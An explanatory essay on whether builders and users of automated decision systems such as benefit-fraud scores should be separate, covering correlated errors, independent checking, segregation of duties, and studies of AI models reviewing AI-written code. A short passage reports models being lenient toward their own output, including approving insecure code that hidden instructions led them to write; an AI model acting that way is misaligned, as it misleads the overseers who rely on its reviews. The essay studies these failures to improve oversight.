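# Who should build an automated decision system and who should use it: how dividing the work affects oversight and error detection

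## The roles around an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about individual cases, or gives staff a score or recommendation to help them decide. Cities use these systems to choose which benefit claims to investigate, courts use them to estimate who will reoffend, and banks use them to grant or refuse credit. The builders design the system, program it or train it on past cases, and change it later, while the users work with its outputs every day. Whether the same people do both jobs affects how likely anyone is to notice an error in the system, report it and get it corrected.

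Deciding who should use an automated decision system is hard because its builder both understands it and has a stake in it. Whoever wrote a scoring rule knows what went into it and where the shortcuts are, and can often quickly spot an output that makes no sense. But that person also chose the shortcuts, and their reputation or income may depend on the rule working.

Research on violence risk tools, the checklists and scoring schemes that psychiatric clinics and prisons use to estimate whether someone will turn violent, shows how hard it is to separate designing a tool from evaluating it. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) pooled studies of nine such tools, covering about 30,000 people. It measured each tool's performance by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool rates a later offender as risky, divided by the odds that it rates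 someone who did not offend as risky. A tool with no predictive value has a ratio of 1. The ratio was 6.22 in studies that a designer of the tool had co-written and 3.08 in independent studies.

The tools may work better in their designers' hands because designers train the raters carefully and stick to the manual, or designers may leave disappointing results unpublished. Singh and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right. Their result is also somewhat fragile, since only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, and the clear difference disappeared when the analysis grouped people at moderate risk with those at low risk instead of high. But a later review, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022), similarly found that studies co-written by a tool's developers typically overestimated performance.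 For two of the eleven tools, only the developers had published a validation that met the review's criteria. A 2025 review, *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, gives both explanations: a developer's involvement often reflects expertise with the instrument, and it may also inflate the estimates.

In an invented example, a city benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. A program scores each claim for suspected error, and the office sends the 500 highest-scoring claims to investigators, who open the file, talk to the claimant and decide whether the claim is wrong. Nobody looks closely at the other 9,500. The users of this system are the investigators, not the claimants the decisions are about.

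### Seven tasks

Building and daily use are two of the seven tasks that Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, distinguish. Their paper accompanies a set of guidelines for employers and works councils, which they developed in cooperation with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, a body that represents employees. In the benefits office the tasks would look roughly like this:

| Task | In the benefits office |
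|---|---|
| Deciding on adoption | The head of the office chooses whether to score claims at all |
| Implementation | Someone fits the score into the office's procedures and staffing |
| Development | Someone designs, programs and revises the score |
| Daily use | Investigators work through the 500 files |
| System security | Someone controls access and guards the program against tampering |
| Data management | Someone keeps the claim records accurate and corrects wrong entries |
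| Evaluation | Someone judges whether the score works well enough to keep |

"Implementation" has two senses. To a programmer, implementing a rule means writing the code that carries it out. GPA's *Einführung von Systemen mit Anwendungen sogenannter „künstlicher Intelligenz“ (KI)* (2022), a checklist from an Austrian trade union, uses the German word in that sense. Adensamer and colleagues mean fitting a system into the organisation that will use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in different terms. In *Appendix A* of its framework for managing AI risks, "development" covers creating, training and testing a model, while "deployment" covers piloting it, checking that it runs alongside older systems and managing the change in the organisation. From here on, "implementation" has only the organisational sense, and programming counts as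 part of building.

The implementer in the benefits office decides how many files to select for review (500 rather than 300, for example), whether investigators see the score or only a list of names, what they record when a claim turns out to be fine, and who reads those records. These choices matter more than they may appear to, because even a faultless program can do harm if the implementer makes them badly. If nobody explains that a high score means "look at this one", some investigators will treat it as a finding against the claimant.

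Organisations can also forget to assign the task of fitting an algorithm into their work. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2022) apply VerA, their tool for mapping responsibilities, to a fictional case in *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?*, a German version of their paper. A mid-sized recruitment agency hires an outside firm, TechSolve, to build an algorithm that matches people to vacancies, and picks two employees to try it out. The agency's working group enters these details into VerA and finds that nobody yet has the job of fitting the algorithm into the agency's work.

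### An assumption without an argument

In their 2021 paper, Adensamer and colleagues modelled their guidelines on organisations with some hierarchy, a fair number of employees and at least some division of labour. As part of this division, they assume that the developers of a system do not go on to use it in their daily work. The guidelines may therefore not apply to very small organisations or ones with flat or unusual decision structures, though the authors think even these could take some inspiration from them.

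This statement describes where the guidelines apply. The paper gives no reason why an organisation should keep the two roles apart, and it has no field evidence on the question because the pandemic stopped the planned case studies. Some of what it reports counts against separation. When an organisation introduces a system, power often shifts from the employees who used to decide cases to external developers, "who know less about the day-to-day application".

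The case for separating builders from users therefore has to come from other sources. These include research on whether a second checker catches what the first one missed, and long-standing control rules such as segregation of duties, under which no one person may carry out all the steps of a sensitive task. None of this was written about benefit scores, and it is unclear how well it applies to them.

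### Four arrangements

Joined and separated roles are the ends of a range, and it helps to have four points on it.

At one end, a single person both builds and uses the system. For example, an investigator in the benefits office who can program might write a script that ranks her share of the month's claims, then work down the list from the top. If a claim near the top looks absurd, she can check the code the same afternoon. Quite possibly nobody else in the office knows the script exists.

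In the second arrangement, one team both builds and uses the system, so the roles are still joined. The office might set up a unit of six in which two analysts maintain the score and also handle their share of the files. No one person has to know everything, but the people who change the score share a room and a manager with the people who use it.

The third arrangement puts the roles in two units of one organisation. Amsterdam is an example, or close to one. The municipality set out to develop its own model for deciding which benefit applications deserved closer scrutiny, according to a report carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The Municipality of Amsterdam says the model, Smart Check, used 15 data points and, in a pilot planned for April to July 2023, labelled each application as worth investigating or not. An employee of the Enforcement Work and Income department then checked the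 result.

In the fourth arrangement, the work is divided between two organisations, which the EU's AI Act calls the provider and the deployer. Rotterdam is the closest real parallel to the invented benefits office. From 2017 the city used a model that the consultancy Accenture had helped to build, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. The model turned 315 inputs, including age, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments, into a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by that score and referred the top 10 percent for investigation. The city stopped using the model at the start of 2022.

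Real cases don't always divide the roles as neatly as this scheme does. Accenture only *helped* to build Rotterdam's model, so the city was involved in building it too. The Municipality of Rotterdam's *Reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, explains that the developers rebuilt the model every year using the results of recent investigations. The builders therefore relied on the users' findings, and an error by either group could affect the other's work. Still, dividing the work between two organisations under a contract creates difficulties that dividing it between two departments does not. NIST warns that technology from an outside supplier may be opaque to the organisation that buys it, and that the two may differ in how much risk they will tolerate.

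### The evaluator

All four arrangements leave open who judges whether the system works. Separating the builder from the user does not settle this.

The recruitment agency's algorithm comes from an outside firm and the agency's employees use it, so building and use are about as separate as they can be. But one of the agency's owners manages the data, shares responsibility for security, and is also supposed to evaluate the results with a co-owner after six months. Adensamer and colleagues identify this as a possible conflict of interest, since evaluation should be as independent as possible of the other tasks. Conversely, the six-person unit in the benefits office both builds and uses its score, but the city's auditors could evaluate the score.

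NIST's *Audience* (2023), another part of the framework, also recommends as best practice that the people who build and use a model be separate from those who verify and validate it. This groups builders with users, and NIST's list of people who operate and monitor a running system includes both designers and users. NIST is revising the framework, but the current version does not support keeping builders out of daily use.

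Separating the evaluator from the builder addresses a different problem from separating the user from the builder. It is meant to remove the builder's stake in the verdict from the evaluation, and the violence risk studies bear on this problem. Those tools were in common use in clinics and prisons, mostly by people who had not designed them, yet the reported accuracy was still about twice as high when the designers did the study. Users can have a stake too. If the investigators' performance targets count the wrong claims they find, they may favour a score that sends them easy ones, which would make them poor judges of whether the score serves the city.

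Separating the builder of an automated decision system from its user changes who sees individual cases and what that person knows when reviewing them. An independent evaluator cannot replace the person who regularly reviews cases. Auditors who spend two weeks a year examining the system's scores will learn a good deal about its average performance, but they will see few of the unusual cases an investigator handles in an ordinary week.

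### Two kinds of error

Whether someone can catch an error also depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose the specification of the benefits score, which describes what the program is supposed to do, includes a rule to raise the score if the income on the claim is more than 10 percent below the income in the tax records. If the programmer mistakenly compares a monthly figure with an annual one, the program departs from its specification and raises the score of almost every claimant with a steady job.

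Suppose another rule raises the score for anyone who has changed address three times in a year, on the theory that people who move a lot forget to report changes. In this city, the people who move often are mostly tenants on short leases, and their claims are no more likely to be wrong than anyone else's. The program counts addresses and applies the rule correctly, so the error is in the specification.

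In its checklist, the union GPA asks whether the algorithm applies its criteria exactly, and separately which assumptions and scientific theories the method rests on. Krüger and Lischka, in *Was zu tun ist, damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen*, draw a similar line between whether a system achieves its goals and whether the goals are sensible. Their distinction is slightly different, because a goal can be misguided without any mistake of fact. For example, the office might predict errors very well and still be wrong to assign its investigators to trivial ones.

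With a trained model, the two kinds of error are harder to tell apart because nobody writes out the rules. The specification is something like "give high scores to claims that resemble the ones investigators found to be wrong". A fault in the training code that swaps two columns of data is an error of the first kind. But if earlier investigators looked hardest at certain groups and so found most errors there, a model that learns this pattern has done what its builders asked. The mistake is in treating past findings as a fair picture of where the errors are. Rotterdam's practice of rebuilding its model from recent investigations carried this risk. In Amsterdam, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, Smart Check disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, among others, which can happen even when the program has no bugs.

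The second kind of error probably deserves more attention than it gets. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) treat automated decision-making as a process that runs from commissioning a system to investigating its effects. They note that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose it serves or in bad assumptions about its design and use. Either kind of error also spreads further than one official's misjudgement. Adensamer and colleagues contrast the "retail bias" of individual human decisions with the "wholesale bias" of a system that applies the same faulty rule to everyone. In the benefits office, the address rule affects every frequent mover among the 10,000 claims, every month, until somebody changes it.

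Finding the income error requires comparing the program with its specification. The builder has both, while an investigator usually has neither. Finding the address error requires comparing the specification with actual claims, and the investigators see 500 of those a month. But the two errors look alike to an investigator, because each puts a claim with nothing wrong in it near the top of the list. Any score will rank some claims like that highly, so a single one is weak evidence of either error.

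## When a second checker finds what the first one missed

The builder of the benefits score is well placed to catch the income error, and the investigators are more likely to catch the address error. If both check, fewer errors should go undetected than if only one does. The size of the reduction depends on whether the two tend to miss the same errors.

### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Suppose one checker misses a fraction a of the errors in a system, and a second misses a fraction b. If the second is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the first caught it, the fraction that both miss is ab. Two such checkers who each miss 40 percent of errors would together miss 16 percent, and a third with the same miss rate would reduce that to about 6 percent.

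This is usually too optimistic, because some errors are harder to find than others. An error that the first checker missed is probably one of the hard ones, so the second checker is likely to miss it too. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences for programs that separate teams write to do the same job, in the hope that they will not all fail at once. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the example of aircraft flight controls. Landing in turbulent wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in calm air. If one program fails, the conditions were probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too, even if the two teams never spoke. Littlewood and colleagues applied the same mathematics to two checks on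 a single program, which is closer to the situation in the benefits office.

Take any particular error e, and let m₁(e) and m₂(e) be the probabilities that the first and second checkers miss it. If they work separately, both miss it with probability m₁(e) × m₂(e). Averaging this product over all the errors gives

joint miss rate = ab + cov(m₁, m₂)

where a and b are the averages of m₁ and m₂, and the covariance is the difference between the average of the products and the product of the averages. It is positive if both checkers tend to miss the same errors, and negative if each is strong where the other is weak. Errors that two checkers tend to miss together are called correlated errors.

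In Eckhardt and Lee's model both sides work in the same way, so m₁ and m₂ are identical and the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. Repeating the same kind of check therefore never catches more errors than multiplying the miss rates predicts, and it catches fewer whenever some errors are harder to find than others. At the extreme, if every programmer finds the same 60 errors and misses the same 40, the second programmer adds nothing. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. The covariance can then be negative, in which case the pair catches more errors than multiplication predicts.

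Suppose half of the errors in the benefits score are programming errors, like the income comparison, and half are specification errors, like the address rule. The builder misses 10 percent of the programming errors and 70 percent of the specification errors, or 40 percent overall. The table shows the share of errors that remain after various people make a second check.

| Second checker | Misses, programming errors | Misses, specification errors | Misses on average | Both checkers miss |
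|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another programmer with the same pattern | 10% | 70% | 40% | 25% |
| Someone equally good at both | 40% | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Someone with the opposite pattern | 70% | 10% | 40% | 7% |
| An investigator who cannot read the code | 100% | 40% | 70% | 19% |

After the other programmer checks, 25 percent of the errors remain (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.25). This is the 16 percent given by multiplying the two overall miss rates, plus 9 percentage points from the covariance. Nearly all the remaining errors are in the specification, and adding a third programmer of the same kind would still leave 17 percent. The person with the opposite pattern is no better on average, but as the second checker they would leave only 7 percent.

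The last row is probably closest to a real investigator. She misses every programming error and a fair number of the specification errors, so alone she is a much worse checker than the second programmer. Yet the office ends up with fewer errors by asking her instead. The percentages are made up, but in general, it matters more that the second checker has different blind spots from the first than that she is a different person.

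Littlewood and colleagues tried the model on real data from railway signalling. Psychologists had taught 88 computer science students the basics of signalling, then trained half to check programs by reading the code and half to test programs by running them. After exclusions, 27 readers and 36 testers looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated signalling programs. Ninety-four percent of the testers missed one fault that only 15 percent of the readers missed. Eighty-one percent of the readers missed another, compared with 28 percent of the testers.

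The students worked alone, so the figures for pairs are calculations from their individual results:

| Faults that remain after two checks | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reader and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, by simple multiplication | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Testers were somewhat worse than readers at finding faults in both programs, yet a reader gained more from a tester's help than from another reader's. In Program 2, the mixed pair did better than simple multiplication would predict. The experiment was small, with only sixteen faults and a group of students, and the advantage isn't guaranteed. A second checker who finds almost nothing is a poor choice, even if her blind spots differ from the first checker's. But the experiment shows that a difference in method can make up for a moderate difference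 in skill.

### Working apart and failing together

A second checker in another department or company can still miss the same errors as the first. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of this in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes how 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification and did not communicate. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

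In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report that the programs were each extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some advocates of running several versions in parallel attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that the critics had misdescribed what they did.

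Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent system often made no difference, as 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

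Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 to 131 per million inputs, when Ron and colleagues combined programs in threes by majority vote. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst trio. Voting corrects an error that only one of the three programs makes, but not one that two of them share.

All of these programs started from the same specification, and a passage that misleads one reader will often mislead another. In the benefits office, a second analyst who receives the specification with the address rule will check that the program counts addresses correctly and approve it. She works independently of the first analyst, but they both started from the same assumption.

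Keeping people apart also has a drawback. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) recount in *Modelling software design diversity* that Airbus used separately written software in several of its aircraft, while Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, and that communication was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. The same trade-off arises between builders and users. An investigator who has never heard the builder's reasons for the address rule is less likely to be persuaded to accept it, but if the two never speak, she also has no chance to tell the builder that people in this city move because their leases run out.

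### Checking one's own work

The example assumed that the builder and the second programmer miss errors at the same rates. But the builder might miss more if people are worse at seeing their own mistakes than other people's. Rules that require a colleague to review each change to a program are partly based on this idea.

The experimental evidence that people miss more errors in their own writing than in someone else's is weaker than one might expect. In a 1993 experiment, people spent half an hour writing an essay on student life, and 20 minutes later they proofread their own essay or someone else's. They found fewer of the errors, such as "student like" for "student life", in their own essay than in an unfamiliar essay by another person. *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* describes two later eye-tracking experiments. The first found no such difference. In the second,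 people studied their own text until they were overfamiliar with it, and even then the difference was weak and not statistically significant.

Proofreaders in the later experiments missed wrong words more often than misspellings. This finding may matter more for the benefits score than the question of authorship does, because the address rule resembles a wrong word. The rule is well formed and runs without an error message, so nothing on the page shows that it is a mistake.

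These experiments also dealt with slips, which a writer recognises as errors as soon as she notices them. A builder who believes that frequent movers forget to report changes can approve the address rule every time she rereads it. Waiting a fortnight before rereading it won't help unless she learns something new about the tenants.

Work on spreadsheets shows more clearly what extra people add. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko asked 60 students to look for eight errors planted in a spreadsheet, first alone and then in groups of three. He took steps to stop them from rushing. The students found 63 percent of the errors on their own, and the groups found 83 percent. A high miss rate is normal in this kind of work. In another paper, Panko cites experiments in which people who inspected program code caught only about half of the errors.

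If three people each miss 37 percent of the errors and their misses are unrelated, all three should miss only about 5 percent. Panko's groups missed 17 percent. The more obvious explanation is that a few of the eight errors were probably hard for everyone, though part of the gap may come from errors that one member found and the group then dropped.

The group meetings never turned up a new error and only pooled what the members had already found alone. This suggests that an office with two checkers should have each of them check the material separately and write down what they find before they talk. Building together doesn't look like a substitute for separate checking. In *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, Panko and Halverson (1996) had people develop a spreadsheet alone, in pairs or in fours, and found that the groups made only moderately fewer errors.

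### When checkers rely on each other

People often check less carefully when they share the job than when they do it alone, which the calculation so far doesn't account for. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when working in a group, where individual contributions are harder to see.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether a second person helps monitor automated processes. In two experiments, participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system either alone or with a partner. The paper's subtitle suggests that a second checker may not catch more errors if both people neglect the checking.

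A machine can have the same effect as a human partner. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 people searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others believed they were in a team with a robot and could see its work. Of the five defects that allowed a comparison, people working alone found an average of 4.2 and those in the robot team found 3.3. The robot team therefore missed about 34 percent, roughly double the 16 percent missed by people working alone.

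People in the robot team seemed to search as thoroughly as the others did, but Cymek and colleagues suspect that they paid less attention to what they were looking at. If that's right, a supervisor would have trouble spotting the problem, because the second check takes as long as it should and covers the whole board. The experiment took place in a laboratory, without skilled workers who work with robots every day. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* also reports the researchers' point that loafing is hard to simulate when participants know someone is watching. The effect in a real workplace could be larger or smaller.

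Putting these figures into the formula gives a rough illustration. Suppose an inspector who works alone misses 16 percent of the defects, and each of two inspectors who rely on each other misses 34 percent. If their misses are unrelated, the pair still misses about 12 percent, a small improvement for twice the labour. If their misses instead have a covariance of 0.045, half that of the two programmers in the earlier example, the pair misses 16 percent, the same as one inspector working alone.

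Builders and users can rely on each other in this way too. The analysts may release a score they know has minor flaws because investigators will look at every file anyway, while the investigators may assume that any score the analysts released has passed its tests. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without looking for evidence against it, can also weaken the check, even when only one person is doing it.

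### AI models that review AI-written work

The builder and the second checker may both be AI models. Coding agents, language models that write and run code on their own, now often review the changes they make. A benefits office that has an agent write its scoring program can ask that agent, a new session of the same model, a different company's model, or a person to check it.

Asking the agent to check its own answer as it goes is the weakest option. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often corrected an error in a user's message but left the same error alone in their own output. This "blind spot" is roughly the share of otherwise correctable errors that a model lets stand in its own text, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average at 64.5 percent across fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error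 reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models mostly had the ability to find the error but weren't using it. *Self-Correction Bench* also measured a blind spot of 41.4 percent in a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

#### A fresh session

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on code and on actions such as sending emails. Each model rated the same work in a new conversation and as a follow-up in the conversation where it had produced the work, and it tended to be more lenient in the follow-up. In one coding test, models rated working code above faulty code 99 percent of the time in a new conversation, 92 percent in a follow-up, and 89 percent when they wrote and rated the code in a single response. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve code with a security flaw that hidden instructions had led them to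 write.

Models were much less lenient when they rated code from other models. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias seems to depend on the code appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn, so it is easy to avoid by copying the code into a new session and asking for the rating there.

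But a less lenient checker doesn't necessarily find more errors. For *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under different conditions. Song scored each review by its F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are right, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7 percent. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from the fresh session's score. The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session also clearly beat this single review, but Song withdrew that claim after excluding a run with records that could not be verified.

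So a fresh session is worth having, particularly if the model will decide whether to approve something, but even the fresh-session reviews found only 27 percent of the planted errors. A new session may lower the model's average miss rate in the formula, but the reviewer still has the same training as the author and is likely to have trouble catching the same errors.

#### Another model

Using a different model should remove some of this overlap. It may also remove self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own answer when judging several. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Not every model favours its own answers, however. *UDA* (2025) found that on one benchmark, models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38 percent below to 90 percent above the ratings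 other models gave. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels naming the author can bias a model's judgement in either direction, which seems to conflict with the small effect of stated authorship that Khullar and colleagues found.

A model will approve a mistake that it would have made itself, even if it has no preference for its own work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions, pairs from 71 models did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. When the researchers used one model to mark the others, it overrated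 models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it shared the mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family.

Adding more models does not necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but on some of them the vote went to a wrong answer that most of the models shared.

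*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how much adding another model helps when writing code. The researchers had twelve models write programs for 224 problems of medium difficulty and combined the programs' outputs by vote. Groups of five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the groups achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain. Varying the instructions, including asking for unconventional solutions, hardly helped.

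These sources disagree on whether models' errors will become more independent as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones. Part of the reason may be that a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, one of which is often especially plausible, while a program can go wrong in many ways. Both studies also tested models older than the best ones now in use. An office that wants a second model as a reviewer would do better to plant some errors and see which ones both models miss than to assume that models from different companies make different mistakes.

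#### A human reviewer

None of these experiments compared a person with a second model as reviewers of the same AI-written work, so the case for a human reviewer is less direct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. People's errors therefore seem to overlap much less than models' errors do. These figures don't establish how much a person's errors overlap with a model's, which is the quantity used in the formula.

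The kinds of error that Song's reviewers missed are a stronger hint. In fresh sessions, the model found 48 percent of the planted factual errors but only 13 percent of the contextual ones, where the work would not suit its intended setting. No review condition exceeded 18 percent on contextual errors. The address rule is a contextual error, and recognizing it takes knowledge of the local housing market, which may not appear in the code or the specification.

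An investigator with that knowledge could catch the address rule whichever model wrote it. She would have to check as if nobody else had, which the circuit board experiment suggests is difficult after a machine has checked the work. She would also have to see the rule itself, or enough of the affected claims to infer that it exists.

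## Conflicts of interest and control over changes

A second check only helps if the person who finds an error wants to see it corrected. Suppose the benefits office judges the analysts who maintain its score by their hit rate, the share of investigated claims that turn out to be wrong. An analyst who discovers that the address rule flags correct claims has a reason to remove it, because the hit rate will rise. If she discovers that the score misses people with undeclared rental income, she gains little by reporting it. The missed claims don't count towards her hit rate, and the repair would take weeks. She may put it off until after her annual review, and she could give honest reasons for the delay.

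Setting a threshold creates a similar conflict. Suppose the office stops selecting a fixed 500 files and instead investigates every claim that scores at least 80 out of 100. This is still about 500 claims a month, of which 150 are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 75 would add 200 claims, of which 20 would be wrong. Investigators would find 170 wrong claims instead of 150, but the hit rate would fall from 30 to 24 percent. A team with a target for wrong claims found will therefore prefer 75, while a team with a hit-rate target will prefer 80. Neither target includes the 180 additional people who would be investigated even though their claims are correct.

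People on either team who have a target to meet and can also change the threshold can improve their figures without improving the system, even if they don't intend to defraud anyone. Similarly, a trading unit at JPMorgan lowered its reported risk in 2012 by adopting a new model of its own.

The usual remedy is segregation of duties, which is much older than computers. In an example from *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990), one clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it and a second clerk issues the cheque, so a fraudulent payment takes three people acting together. The rule also guards against mistakes. Botha and Eloff, in *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments*, trace the idea in computing back to Saltzer and Schroeder, who started from the observation that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock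 that needs one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

### Clark and Wilson's rules

The best-known version for software comes from a 1987 paper by David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprint it in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses often care more about who can change a record than who can read it, which is what military security rules mostly control.

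They call the data that an organisation wants to protect *constrained data items*. In the benefits office these would include the claim records, the scores and the threshold. People may change them only through approved programs, called *transformation procedures*, each of which must turn valid data into valid data. A *certifier* vouches that a procedure does so and decides which data items it may act on. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and someone must check that the list satisfies segregation of duties. Every procedure also writes enough to an append-only log for an auditor to reconstruct what happened.

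Under rule E4, an agent who can certify an entity "may not have any execute rights with respect to that entity" (UC Davis, *ECS 153A, Computer & Information Security & Privacy I*, lecture outline, 2026). Whoever certifies the scoring program therefore can't be one of the investigators who use it.

E4 keeps a program's certifier away from the files, but it doesn't restrict the program's author. An analyst could therefore write the scoring program, have someone else certify it and then work through the files herself. The investigator who ranks her own cases with a script she wrote is both author and certifier, since nobody else has looked at the script.

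Two readers of the paper, Donn Parker and Peter Neumann, went further in their summary of the workshop for Katzke and Ruthberg. They wrote that segregation of duties requires an organisation to keep the programmer of an application from using it on live cases, but they gave this as an example and did not argue for it. Presumably they worried that a programmer could leave something in the program that only she knows how to exploit.

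Sandhu doubted that keeping programmers from using their own software is enough once software makes the decisions. Others had argued that a single program could then prepare, approve and issue a cheque, provided that its programmer did not use it in production. Sandhu wanted to keep three programs and prevent any one programmer from modifying all of them. The same argument would apply to a benefits office that let software suspend payments on its own. Barring the programmer from daily use would do little there, because daily use no longer involves human decisions. A better safeguard would be to have one program flag a claim, another confirm the grounds and a third stop the payment, with different people in charge of the code.

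### Permissions that depend on earlier steps

Fixed roles can be too rigid for a small office. Nash and Poland's 1990 paper *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* describes a purchasing department where clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. When invoices pile up, an officer with spare time will enter some of them, which does no harm as long as someone else verifies them. The paper therefore proposes that a person may do any step she is authorised to do, provided she has done no other step on the same item. The software can enforce this by recording who did each step on each invoice.

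They also expected people to get round any rule that stopped the work. If the only authorised person in the office at lunchtime has already handled an earlier step for an invoice, someone will borrow a password. They proposed letting a second person redo the earlier step and take responsibility for it, like crossing out a signature on a document and signing again.

Under this rule, the six-person unit in the benefits office could keep its combined roles. An analyst could write one change, review a colleague's change the next day and work through files in between. The weakness is that the software only checks whether two names differ. Botha and Eloff therefore add a category of conflicting users, people who may gain by conspiring, such as two brothers who could approve each other's orders. Two analysts who share a hit-rate target gain from the same changes even without conspiring.

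### One change from proposal to use

In the earlier example of the lower threshold, the head of investigations proposes moving it from 80 to 75 and attaches trial figures. An analyst writes the one-line change. A second analyst reviews it, runs the new version on last month's claims and confirms that it selects about 700 of them. A manager outside the unit, whose targets include neither the hit rate nor the number of wrong claims found, approves it. Someone in IT operations releases it to the live system, and the log records what changed, when, and who carried out each step. The next morning the investigators start using the new threshold, which gives them longer lists.

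Some of these steps should not be in the same hands:

| Steps to keep apart | What the separation prevents |
|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing | The author misses her own mistake, or lets through a shortcut she knows about |
| Proposing and approving | Someone who gains from longer lists decides that the lists will be longer |
| Writing and releasing | The live program differs from the version that the reviewer read |
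| Approving and using | An investigator with a target to meet sets the threshold that supplies her files |
| Any of these steps and control of the log | Someone removes the traces of an unapproved change |

Two people are enough to keep the first four pairs apart. One can propose the change, write it and use the result. The other can review, approve and release the change, provided she works on no files herself. The log needs a third person, preferably from outside the unit.

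Investigators can safely propose changes to the system they use, and probably should, because they see the cases that suggest a change. It is harder to judge whether the same person should write changes and use the system, the two roles that Parker and Neumann wanted to separate. If other people review, approve and release her work, an analyst who also works on files can't put an unreviewed version into the live system or set the threshold to suit herself. But she could still use inside knowledge, for instance by leaving a tax field empty for a friend because she knows this keeps the claim's score under 75. Separating builders from users therefore gives some protection against deliberate abuse, but it adds little to the protection that the other separations already give against the milder conflict over targets.

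### Arguing for and against a change

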